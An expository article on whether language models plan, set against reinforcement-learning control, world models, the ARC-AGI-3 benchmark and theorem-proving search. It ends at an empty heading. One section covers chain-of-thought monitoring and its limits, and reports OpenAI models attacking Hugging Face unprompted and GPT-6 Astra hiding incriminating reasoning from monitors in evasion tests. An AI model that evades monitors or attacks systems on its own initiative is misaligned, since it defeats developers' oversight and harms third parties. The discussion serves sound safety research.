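# Planning in language models: next-token prediction compared with planning in reinforcement learning and proof search

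## Predicting the next token: objective, output and computation

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given text such as a question or the start of a computer program, it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, called a token. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude work this way. Planning, roughly, means having a goal, considering options for reaching it, predicting what each option would lead to, and choosing one before acting. People disagree about whether a system that produces text one token at a time can plan in this sense, and the usual objection is that it "only predicts the next token". Much of the disagreement comes from using that phrase without distinguishing how engineers trained the network, what form its output takes and what happens inside it.

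### How a transformer produces text

A token is the unit of text the network processes, usually a word or part of one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the examples of "apple", which is a single token, and "unbelievable", which splits into "un", "believ" and "able". Engineers fix the full list of tokens, called the vocabulary, before training, and a separate program called a tokenizer converts text into tokens and back.

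Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of network that consists of a stack of layers. One run through the stack, from input to output, is a forward pass. It starts by turning each token into a long list of numbers. Every layer then updates the list at every position in the text. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step transforms the result at each position separately. The numbers that the layers compute along the way are the network's hidden activations, which the user never sees. After the last layer, a component called the prediction head turns the activations at the latest position into one probability for each token in the vocabulary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula, which in simplified notation is:

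P(next token | all tokens so far) = softmax(W h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at the latest position, W and b are numbers the network learned in training, and softmax is a function that converts a set of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. After "She poured the coffee into her", a network might give "cup" a probability of 0.5 and "mug" 0.3, and spread the remaining 0.2 over thousands of other tokens.

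The network outputs only probabilities for the next token. A decoding rule outside the network then chooses the token, and may always take the most probable one or draw one at random according to the probabilities (Lin, 2026, *Six misconceptions about large language models*). The chosen token is added to the input for the next forward pass. A model that generates text this way, with each token conditioned on those before it, is called autoregressive.

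*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a recent model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model's main network has 40 layers and 552 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and it uses about 16 billion of them to generate each token.

When the network processes a new token, its attention steps use activations it already computed at earlier positions. Raschka, a writer on language-model architecture, explains that the software keeps the necessary values in memory, in the KV cache (for "keys" and "values"), and reuses them at every step. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash accepts up to a million tokens of context, and the part of its cache that covers the whole context takes 890 bytes per token, or a little under a gigabyte when the context is full. The cache saves computation but doesn't change the activations in an ordinary transformer, because earlier positions receive no information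 from later ones and recomputing their activations would give the same values.

Later forward passes can use results computed at earlier words, even when those results appear nowhere in the text, and this access is what matters for planning. For example, if the network computes something relevant to the twelfth word of a sentence while processing the fifth, the forward passes for the words in between can use it.

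This access has a limit, which Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) show in a diagram of the transformer in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Hidden activations carry information forward along the text and upward through the layers, but never from a later layer to an earlier one. Information can return to earlier layers only through a token that the model writes, which enters the next forward pass at the first layer. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the result of the one before, therefore has to pass through written text at some point. To measure how much can happen without written text, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest path through the computation that avoids any readable bottleneck such as written tokens. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops this measure further.

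### Pretraining and what follows it

Pretraining is the first and most familiar stage of training. Engineers run the network on an enormous body of existing text and adjust its parameters so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. The quantity they minimise is the average of the negative logarithm of that probability:

L = −(1/T) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where T is the number of tokens and xₜ is the token at position t. If the coffee sentence went on with "cup", the penalty at that position would be −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If it went on with "thermos", and the network had given "thermos" a probability of 0.01, the penalty would be about 4.6. Throughout pretraining the network receives the true preceding text and never its own guesses, a practice known as teacher forcing. This lets it produce the predictions for every position of a text in parallel, as *The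 Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) notes. DeepSeek pretrained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens of text and images. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts the text in that model's training corpus at more than 10 trillion tokens.

Current systems then go through further training, much of which has a different aim. Engineers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning on curated examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model generates a complete response, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. The score can reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right.

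Training a model to operate a computer is very different from training it to imitate text, because there need not be an existing document whose next token it should match. In Raschka's account, engineers give the model a task in an application and supply screenshots. The model outputs mouse and keyboard actions, the computer carries them out, and the model receives new screenshots. This repeats until the task succeeds or fails, and the outcome provides the training signal.

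Developers no longer train these systems by prediction alone. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trained a separate expert model for each area, such as mathematics or coding, by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to reproduce the experts' output probabilities. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its current flagship model, OpenAI attributes the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Lin points out that training after pretraining changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills.

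This training produces long chains of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer and can then read back. OpenAI says that it uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to write these chains, and that in the process the models learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Korbak and colleagues describe the chain as a form of working memory. The network can write down an intermediate result and then take it back in at the lowest layer. Training that rewards only the final answer favours chains that help the model reach that answer, but puts no direct pressure on them to record everything the network computed.

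### What "it only predicts the next token" runs together

The phrase "predicting the next token" can describe a language model's training objective, which is the quantity that training increases or decreases; the form of its output, which arrives one token at a time; or the computation its layers do to produce the probabilities. Engineers regularly change one of these without changing another.

*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) notes that DeepSeek trained its V3 model to predict more than just the next token at each position. A model trained this way can still write its text one token at a time. For the later V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek left the extra predictions out of the main network's pretraining. It then trained an additional module that speeds up generation by drafting upcoming tokens for the main network to verify. Reinforcement learning changes the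 objective more drastically but keeps the form of the output. Engineers can also change the output without redesigning the layers beneath it, by replacing the prediction head with one that gives a single score for a whole text.

The computation matters most for planning, and we can infer very little about it from the form of the output. A comedian telling a joke and a wedding guest improvising a toast both utter one word at a time, so their transcripts would have the same form. But the comedian settled on the last line before she began and picks the earlier words to set it up, while the guest may start a sentence with no idea how it will end. Speakers generally do think ahead. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) cites decades of linguistic research indicating that people predict language some words ahead, and sometimes whole sentences ahead.

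The comparison shows only that output produced one word at a time can follow a choice made in advance. It gives no reason to believe that language models make such choices. One relevant difference is that a person can stop and think before the next word, while a standard transformer, according to the same paper, does a fixed amount of processing for each token and has to write more tokens to do more.

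In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, the philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) dispute the computer scientist Murray Shanahan's claim about next-token prediction that "it is an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does". They argue that a thing's function can change when its maker refines it for a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its maker started refining it as one. WD-40 is still a water displacer, in their view, because its maker never reworked it for its other uses. They liken language models to Play-Doh because developers go on to optimise them for answering questions and giving advice.

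That argument concerns what the system is for. It counters the view that the pretraining objective fully describes the system, but it does not show whether the system plans, because a model could give good travel advice from learned habits without looking ahead. Another argument in the paper is more relevant to planning. It compares two hypothetical models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so prediction cannot explain why the first does well on questions about 1970s pitchers and badly on questions about whisking an egg. Any explanation has to refer to what each network learned. Similarly, whether a model plans depends on what its layers compute, which people have to find out by examining the network or testing what it can do.

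Lin makes a related point about complete products. When software treats a model's output as a command, runs it and feeds the result back as input, next-token prediction can serve as a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions. Shanahan's engineering fact still holds at each step of that loop.

### Why unwritten plans matter

The question matters in practice because developers supervise their models partly by reading what the models write. A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that scans a model's written reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour. If a model can form a plan in its hidden activations and act on it without writing it down, the monitor will miss the plan. Korbak and colleagues, who recommend this kind of monitoring, also caution that a chain of thought can look benign if the harmful reasoning takes place in the activations. The protection a monitor offers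 therefore depends on how much a model can compute between one written token and the next.

In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Investigators relied on the models' written reasoning to piece together what had happened. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*, that reading these chains of thought was one of the only ways to do so.

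Two months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. Most of the evidence for this comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so it indicates more about what the model can do than about what it ordinarily does. OpenAI concluded that it needs auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. The obvious option is to examine hidden activations. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites recent studies in which researchers predicted misaligned behaviour more reliably from activations than from the written reasoning.

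Design changes could widen the gap between what a model computes and what it writes. Kahn describes press reports that Astra uses a "looped" transformer, which passes activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. OpenAI researchers responded that the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka considers the reports plausible but notes that OpenAI has not officially confirmed the design. He also finds the alarm somewhat misplaced. He argues that ordinary layers also add hidden computation before the next token, so every transformer does some unwritten reasoning, and a larger conventional model would raise the same concern as a looped one.

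The rough definition of planning in terms of goals, options and consequences covers three notions, and how much of that hidden computation counts as planning depends on which one is meant. In reinforcement learning, planning means choosing actions by predicting how an environment will respond to them, as a chess program does when it judges a move by the replies it allows. In proof search, it means finding a chain of valid steps from accepted premises to a theorem, with no opponent or chance events to account for. In everyday problem solving, it means choosing a method before carrying it out, such as deciding to work backwards from a puzzle's solution. A system might do one of these well and another badly, so evidence that a language model plans in one sense is not necessarily evidence that it plans in the others.

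## Planning as control: choosing actions by their predicted consequences

In a control problem an agent acts, the world responds, and the agent acts again. Researchers in reinforcement learning describe this exchange as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set of states s, the situations the agent can be in
- a set of actions a
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
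- a reward function R(s, a), a number for how good the immediate result is
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward for every step the agent has to wait for it

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Chess nearly satisfies this assumption, since what a player can do depends on the current position and hardly at all on earlier moves.

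The value V(s) of a state is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible. The Bellman equation relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

For each action, a planner adds the immediate reward to the discounted average value of the states the action may lead to. The value of the current state is the highest of these totals, and the best action is the one with that total.

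Suppose an agent can choose action A, which gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing later, or action B, which gives no reward now but leads to a second state where the agent receives a reward of 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, A has a value of 1 and B has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. An agent that considered only the immediate reward would choose A, the worse option.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (second edition, 2018) defines planning as any computation that takes a model of the environment as input and produces or improves a policy for acting in it. The arithmetic above qualifies because it used the known consequences of A and B to make a choice. The definition doesn't specify when the computation happens. In decision-time planning, the agent computes after it reaches a state to choose an action there, as a chess program does when it examines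 thousands of continuations before each move. In background planning, the agent uses its model between decisions to improve a stored policy, or stored values, for many states at once. For example, a warehouse robot could simulate thousands of routes overnight and drive the next morning without simulating anything.

Engineers often use model-predictive control for decision-time planning. The controller uses its model to compare sequences of, say, ten actions, and carries out only the first action of the best sequence. It then observes the result and plans ten steps ahead again. Replanning limits the harm from an inaccurate model, because each new plan starts from the observed result rather than the predicted one.

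### Telling a plan from a habit

Model-free agents learn from experience, without using a model, how much reward each action tends to bring, or simply which action to take, and store the result. After enough episodes of the example above, a model-free agent will store values of 1 for A and 4.5 for B, and so choose B. A planner would also choose B, so we can't tell from this choice which kind of agent made it.

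Cutting the payoff from 5 to 0 can reveal it. Suppose an experimenter places the agent directly in the second state, where it now receives nothing, and then returns it to the start. An agent that consults a model at decision time has updated the reward for the second state, so it computes B's value as 0.9 × 0 = 0 and switches to A. The model-free agent has learned that the second state is worthless, but its stored value for choosing B at the start is still 4.5. If each unrewarded attempt reduces that value by a tenth, the agent will choose B another 15 times before the value drops below 1. A background planner switches once it has had time to rerun its model and update its stored values.

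Psychologists run this revaluation test on rats. They train a rat to press a lever for food, separately pair the food with illness, and then check whether the rat still presses. A rat that stops is using what it knows about the lever's outcome, while one that keeps pressing is following a habit.

A model-free policy can pass this test without simulating anything if its training covered many versions of the same problem, with the payoff supplied as an input each time. Such a policy may switch to A as soon as the input changes to 0, because training included that case. Passing is good evidence of planning only if the change differs from anything in training.

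### MuZero: planning with a learned model

Google DeepMind's MuZero is a clear case of planning because its designers built the model and the search as identifiable parts. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports superhuman play in the three board games and state-of-the-art results on Atari video games. Its predecessor AlphaZero searched using the actual rules of each game, whereas MuZero learns the model it searches with. It works as follows:

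1. A network converts the current observation, such as an image of the board, into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers.
2. Another network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. This network is the learned model.
3. A further network takes a hidden state and outputs a policy, meaning a probability for each move, along with an estimate of the state's value.
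4. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses these networks to explore imagined futures. It follows promising moves down a tree, adds a new hidden state at the end, evaluates it, and passes the estimate back to the moves that led there. Moves that look good receive more visits, with some allowance for moves the search has rarely tried.
5. MuZero plays a move that received many visits, observes what happens, and searches again from the new position.
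6. Training adjusts the networks. It pulls the policy towards the proportions in which the search visited each move, the value estimates towards the results that followed, and the predicted rewards towards the actual ones.

Training only requires the hidden states to support accurate predictions of rewards, values and good moves, so they need not resemble a board. The designers write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

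The last step gradually trains the policy network to reproduce the search's choices. Suppose MuZero must choose between actions A and B, and its policy network initially gives each a probability of 50%. If the search spends 90 of its 100 visits on B, training moves the policy towards 90% for B. Eventually the policy network will choose B in one step, without any search. A policy that immediately gives the answer a search would have found is called an amortised policy.

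That policy network would fail the revaluation test on its own. The full system would also fail at first, because its reward predictions are stored in trained parameters, which would still predict 5. Once training had corrected those predictions, however, the search could choose A even while the policy network still gave B a higher probability. A planner's flexibility is therefore limited by the process that updates its model. Planning is also much easier to locate in MuZero than in networks with no separate search procedure, such as those that researchers have studied in Sokoban and chess.

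### What the world is for a language model

Text generation fits the same framework. The state is the text so far, an action is the choice of a next token, and the transition function adds that token to the text. The outcome of every action is known in advance, so a model does not need to learn these dynamics. The hard part is evaluating the actions. To choose well between two opening sentences for an essay, a system has to estimate how good the essay could become after each one, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token continuations. The soft Bellman equation, a variant of the standard one, connects next-token probabilities with this future value.

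When a language model acts as an agent, its words have effects outside the text. For example, an agent asked to free up disk space might find a folder that looks unused. If it writes a command to delete the folder, the command will be added to the text, but whether the deletion breaks another program depends on facts about the computer. The agent has to predict that outcome or find out by trying. Conversation is an intermediate case, because what the user writes next depends partly on what the model wrote.

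### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun, who long led AI research at Meta, argues that planning requires a model that predicts the consequences of actions, and that language models lack one. His 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes an agent that can either react or deliberate. When it reacts, a policy maps its perceptions directly to an action. When it deliberates, an actor module proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the resulting states, and a cost module scores those states. The actor then revises the sequence to lower the predicted cost. LeCun compares this to model-predictive control. He also proposes training the reactive policy on the results of deliberation, much as MuZero's policy network learns from search.

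By this standard, a language model that produces each token directly from the preceding text is reacting rather than planning, even if its answers are excellent. LeCun also thinks text contains too little information about the physical world, and he separately argues that errors compound as an output grows longer.

His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract description of the future and leaves out the raw detail. A robot that might knock a glass off a table needs to predict that the glass will fall, but it has no use for the exact shape of the splash. *LeWorldModel* (2026) introduces a recent JEPA that learns from pixels and tests its planning on navigation, motion planning and object manipulation. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) sets out how such a model imagines several steps ahead. An encoder E turns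 the current observation o₀ into an embedding, a list of numbers e₀ = E(o₀). A predictor F then applies a proposed series of actions one at a time:

ê₁ = F(e₀, a₀), ê₂ = F(ê₁, a₁), and so on up to ê_H

The planner compares these predicted embeddings with the embedding of a goal, such as a picture of a block in its target position, and searches for actions that bring the two close together. It never generates an image. Training pushes the predictor's output to match the encoder's embedding of the actual next observation. An encoder that gave every observation the same embedding would make prediction perfect but useless, so the training objective includes a second term that prevents this collapse.

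Such models can control real machines. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model on internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could plan pick-and-place movements for robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied no training data. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes the success of JEPA planning to a model that both takes the agent's actions as input and predicts in embedding space.

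This evidence supports LeCun's view that learned world models are useful for control. His case against language models would also require that a network without a separate world-model module fails to learn a world model, which this evidence does not establish. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have applied "world model" to predictors of an environment's dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, among other things. The term causes some confusion here because a system may have a world model in one of these senses and not in another.

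### Must a capable agent have a world model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, whatever its architecture, must have learned the transition probabilities of its environment, P(s′ | s, a), to within some error. They define a world model as this approximation.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities, in which every state can be reached from every other. The agent observes the full state, takes a goal as input, and chooses its actions deterministically. Goals consist of sub-goals in a set order and may include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine through a series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals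 in its longest sequence.

The agent does not have to be perfect. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability p, this one must achieve it with probability at least (1 − δ)p, for every goal up to depth n. Richens and colleagues then give a procedure that recovers an estimate P̂ of each transition probability from the agent's choices alone, with error

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

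If a transition happens half the time and an optimal agent handles goals of depth 101, the estimate of the transition's probability is off by at most 0.07. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the bound rises to 0.1. So even an unreliable agent must have an accurate model if the goals it handles are deep enough.

The procedure gives the agent a choice between incompatible goals. For example, a robot that will push a sticky door ten times must first commit to either the door opening at most six times or the door opening more than six times. A competent robot commits to the more likely outcome. Repeating the choice with different thresholds narrows the estimate of how often the door opens.

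The result depends on long horizons: Richens and colleagues also show that an agent concerned only with its next state can be optimal even if its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. They tested the recovery procedure on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agent learned to handle deeper goals.

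The theorem supports LeCun's belief that general competence requires a world model, but it weakens any argument that a system lacks one because of how it was trained. A network trained on text would need a world model too if it met the theorem's conditions. It isn't clear that language-model agents meet these conditions, because an agent working on a website or a large codebase sees only part of the state, and other people can change the rest. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to settings closer to these, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to compute a world model.

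Neither result shows that an agent plans. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent could, for example, look up each action in a huge table that lists the best one for every goal and every history. Their procedure would extract an accurate world model from the table, even though the agent would be following stored answers without planning.

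### Language models as controllers: ARC-AGI-3

In 2026, the most closely watched test of how well language models control unfamiliar environments has been *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of small turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that at each step the agent receives a 64×64 grid of colour codes and a set of legal actions. It receives no rules, list of objects or stated goal. In Markov decision process terms, the agent has to discover the transition function and the reward by acting, then plan with what it has learned.

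The score depends on efficiency. For each level, ARC Prize divides a human baseline number of actions by the agent's number and, according to The Decoder, squares the result. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline earns a quarter of the credit, so a score of 1% does not mean that the agent solved 1% of the levels. People with no prior knowledge of the games solved all 135 environments.

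At the launch in March 2026, the best language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored only 0.37%. Newer models hardly improved on that. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on July 9 and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% on July 24. In early September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness.

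A harness is the software that connects a model to the game, and the choice of harness greatly affects the score. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests in a form that outsiders cannot read, and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. Astra scored 99.9% with this harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the coverage compared this figure with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness.

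OpenAI had already found a similar effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the software retained the model's reasoning and compacted its context, with no change to the trained parameters. The lower score therefore partly reflected lost information, not just the model's ability to plan.

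By November several systems had scored at or near 100% on the benchmark. ARC Prize's results table gives GPT-6.2 a score of 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. The table lists one score per model without specifying the harness, and its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, so these scores should not be compared with the 62.7%. Many other recent models still fail. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark Open both scored 89% on the original ARC-AGI, a set of static puzzles, but only 2.82% and 0.42% respectively on the interactive games. Evidently, a model can be good at finding the rule behind a fixed set of examples and still be unable to control an environment whose rules it has to discover by acting.

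The best agents also needed little trial and error. With the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. An agent relying on trial and error would be unlikely to do this, so Astra probably worked out how each game behaved and used that to choose its moves. Its notes support this explanation. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists changes to coloured mechanisms in the order it intended to make them. ARC Prize describes such notes as compact symbolic world models.

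This is good evidence that the complete system plans, but much of the planning visibly happens outside the network's hidden activations. When ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox for running code, the model wrote its own game simulators and search algorithms. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols, and another that checked its predictions against what happened. Zeng and colleagues built a harness on the same idea, in which a language model writes the rules of each game as a program, tests the program against past observations and plans inside it. They report a score of 95.35% on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize has not verified that figure, and their procedure reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. In these cases the planning fits Sutton and Barto's definition exactly, but an ordinary program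 performs the search.

With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness. The adapter let it build on earlier work, and each move gave it a new observation, so it did not have to compute a whole solution before acting. The score therefore cannot show whether the network planned by comparing possible futures internally or applied learned rules of thumb to each new position. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomes the signs of symbolic world models, which he has long advocated, but adds that outsiders know little about how the system works or how robust the ability is.

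ARC Prize cautions that its games have deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals, unlike most real situations. A revaluation test would measure something the scores don't. Researchers could change what a control does, or what counts as winning, partway through a level and check whether the agent's next moves fit the new rule before it has had a chance to practise. Running the test with and without the agent's notes would indicate how much its planning depends on written text.

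## Planning as proof construction: finding a chain of valid steps to a goal

An agent in a control problem has to allow for the possibility that its actions may not have the effects it predicted. If it knew exactly what every action would do, it could plan by deduction. From a description of the starting position and each action's effects, it could prove that a particular series of actions reaches the goal. Some of the earliest AI planners worked this way, treating the search for a plan as a search for a proof. Programs that look for mathematical proofs today face much the same problem, and many use a language model to choose the steps.

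### Reading a plan off a proof

John McCarthy introduced the situation calculus in 1963 to describe a changing world in logic. In the version now in common use, a situation is the list of actions performed so far. S₀ is the initial situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. Facts that can change, called fluents, are written with the situation in which they hold, so On(C, A, S₀) means that block C is on block A at the start. Precondition axioms specify when an action is possible, and effect axioms specify what it changes.

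In 1969 the computer scientist Cordell Green used a theorem prover as a planner. He gave it the axioms and had it prove that the goal holds in some situation. The prover assumes that no such situation exists and derives a contradiction. To do this, it has to replace the unknown situation with a specific one, which is a plan because a situation is a history of actions.

Suppose block C is on block A, while A and B are on the table, and the goal is to have A on B. A robot can move one block at a time, under these axioms:

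- Precondition: the robot can move x onto y if both are clear, meaning that nothing is on top of them. The table always counts as clear.
- Effects: after the move, x is on y, and whatever x was on before is clear.
- Persistence: a block that was clear stays clear unless the move puts something on it.

The prover has to establish ∃s On(A, B, s), or "there is a situation s in which A is on B". Reasoning backwards from the goal, it can proceed as follows:

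1. A will be on B if the robot moves it there, so s can be do(move(A, B), s′), provided that A and B are both clear in the earlier situation s′.
2. A is not clear at the start because C is on it. Moving C to the table would clear it, and the robot can do that immediately because C is clear. So s′ can be do(move(C, Table), S₀).
3. B is clear at the start, and by the persistence axiom it is still clear after C has moved to the table.

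The proof is complete, with s = do(move(A, B), do(move(C, Table), S₀)). Reading this term from the inside out gives the plan, which is to put C on the table and then put A on B.

### The frame problem and STRIPS

The last step of that proof depends on an axiom about what moving C leaves unchanged. Without it, the prover could show that C had moved but not that B was still clear. This is the frame problem. A description of what an action changes does not imply that everything else stays the same. In a world with 20 actions and 100 fluents, a programmer might have to write up to 2,000 of these axioms. After each move, the prover has to apply them to every fact the plan still needs, so long plans require many trivial deductions.

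Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson avoided most of this work in STRIPS, a planner they developed in 1971 at the Stanford Research Institute. STRIPS stores the current state as a list of facts. Each action is defined by its preconditions, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. Moving C from A to the table deletes On(C, A) and adds On(C, Table) and Clear(A). Everything else on the list, including Clear(B), stays there automatically. STRIPS searches for a plan by trying actions and updating the list. It needs theorem proving only for questions about a single state, such as whether an action's preconditions hold. Researchers still write many planning benchmarks in PDDL, a language descended from this notation.

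Separating the two tasks made planning more practical but not easy in general. Deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Logicians also found a more compact way to handle the frame problem. In 1991 Ray Reiter proposed a single axiom for each fluent, under which the fluent is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was already true and the action didn't make it false.

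A year later, Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed planning as satisfiability. Their method fixes the length of the plan and writes a single formula whose variables stand for statements such as "the robot moves C to the table at step 1". A general-purpose solver then looks for an assignment of true or false to each variable that makes the formula true. For the three blocks, it would find no such assignment with a plan length of one, but would find the plan above with a length of two. The plan is a satisfying assignment rather than a proof. The solver produces a proof only when it shows that no plan of a given length exists.

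### How proving a theorem becomes a search

A proof assistant is a program in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs as code so that a computer can check them. Most of the systems discussed below use one called Lean. While a proof is unfinished, Lean displays the proof state, which consists of the remaining goals and the assumptions available for each. The user enters a tactic, a command that closes a goal or replaces it with new ones. For example, the tactic "linarith" closes a goal by finding a contradiction in a set of inequalities. The proof is finished when no goals remain.

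This is a planning problem in which proof states are the states, tactics are the actions, and Lean computes the result of each action. Unlike an action in the blocks example, one tactic can open several goals. *LeanTree* (2025) illustrates this with a theorem about when the product of two natural numbers is zero. A prover can split the proof by whether each number is zero, which yields four goals, and it has to close all of them.

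The resulting search tree branches in two ways. It branches when the prover chooses among tactics, and only one of them has to work. It also branches when a tactic produces several goals, and the prover must then prove all of them, just as a forced win in chess needs an answer to each of the opponent's possible replies. If a prover has a 90% chance of proving each of four goals, and the chances are independent, it has only a 66% chance of proving all four.

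Goals aren't always independent, however. To prove that some even number is greater than 10, a prover might leave the number unspecified and create two goals, proving that it is even and proving that it is greater than 10. Choosing 2 closes the first goal but makes the second impossible. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) looks for such dependencies between goals and separates only those that are independent. The program can then work on the separate goals in parallel and reuse the results.

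### Language models that propose one step at a time

OpenAI's GPT-f established the basic method in 2020, with a language model that proposes steps and a separate program that searches. *LeanReasoner* (2024) uses a version of it for Lean:

1. The search begins with the theorem as its only goal.
2. The program picks a promising goal, and the language model suggests 64 tactics for it.
3. Lean runs the tactics. The program discards those that fail and adds the results of the others to the tree.
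4. The program skips branches that would repeat earlier states, and continues until it finds a complete proof, runs out of states or reaches a three-minute limit.

The GPT-f approach ranks unfinished branches largely by the probability the model assigned to their tactics. This can send the search down the wrong branches, because a tactic that is common in textbooks may be useless for the theorem at hand. *HyperTree Proof Search* added a learned value function that estimates whether the prover can close a goal, and used it in a form of Monte Carlo tree search, the procedure MuZero uses for games.

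*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof extended this approach. Its designers first built a large training curriculum by automatically translating informal problems into Lean. A network proposes tactics for each proof state, and tree search explores the resulting states, with a special node wherever a tactic opens several goals that all need proof. As in MuZero, the search results train the network. On very hard problems, AlphaProof keeps training during the attempt, using variations of the problem. Unlike MuZero, AlphaProof doesn't have to learn how its environment behaves, because Lean returns the exact result of every tactic.

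In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal result, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). *Aristotle* (2025) describes a later system from the company Harmonic that also uses tree search, but gives the model an informal proof, if one is available, to use when choosing tactics, so a written outline can narrow the search before it starts.

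Recent work has reduced the computation the method needs. *NanoProof* (2026) reports solving 50.8% of the test problems in miniF2F, a standard set of 244 competition-style and textbook problems, with 16 attempts per problem and over 10,000 times less computation than AlphaProof. In the same month, *Symbolic Search Is Not Exhausted* (2026) reported 50.0%, about two problems fewer, with one attempt per problem and no language model. On problems at this level, a well-organised conventional search can evidently do much of what a small trained model contributes.

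### Language models that write the whole proof

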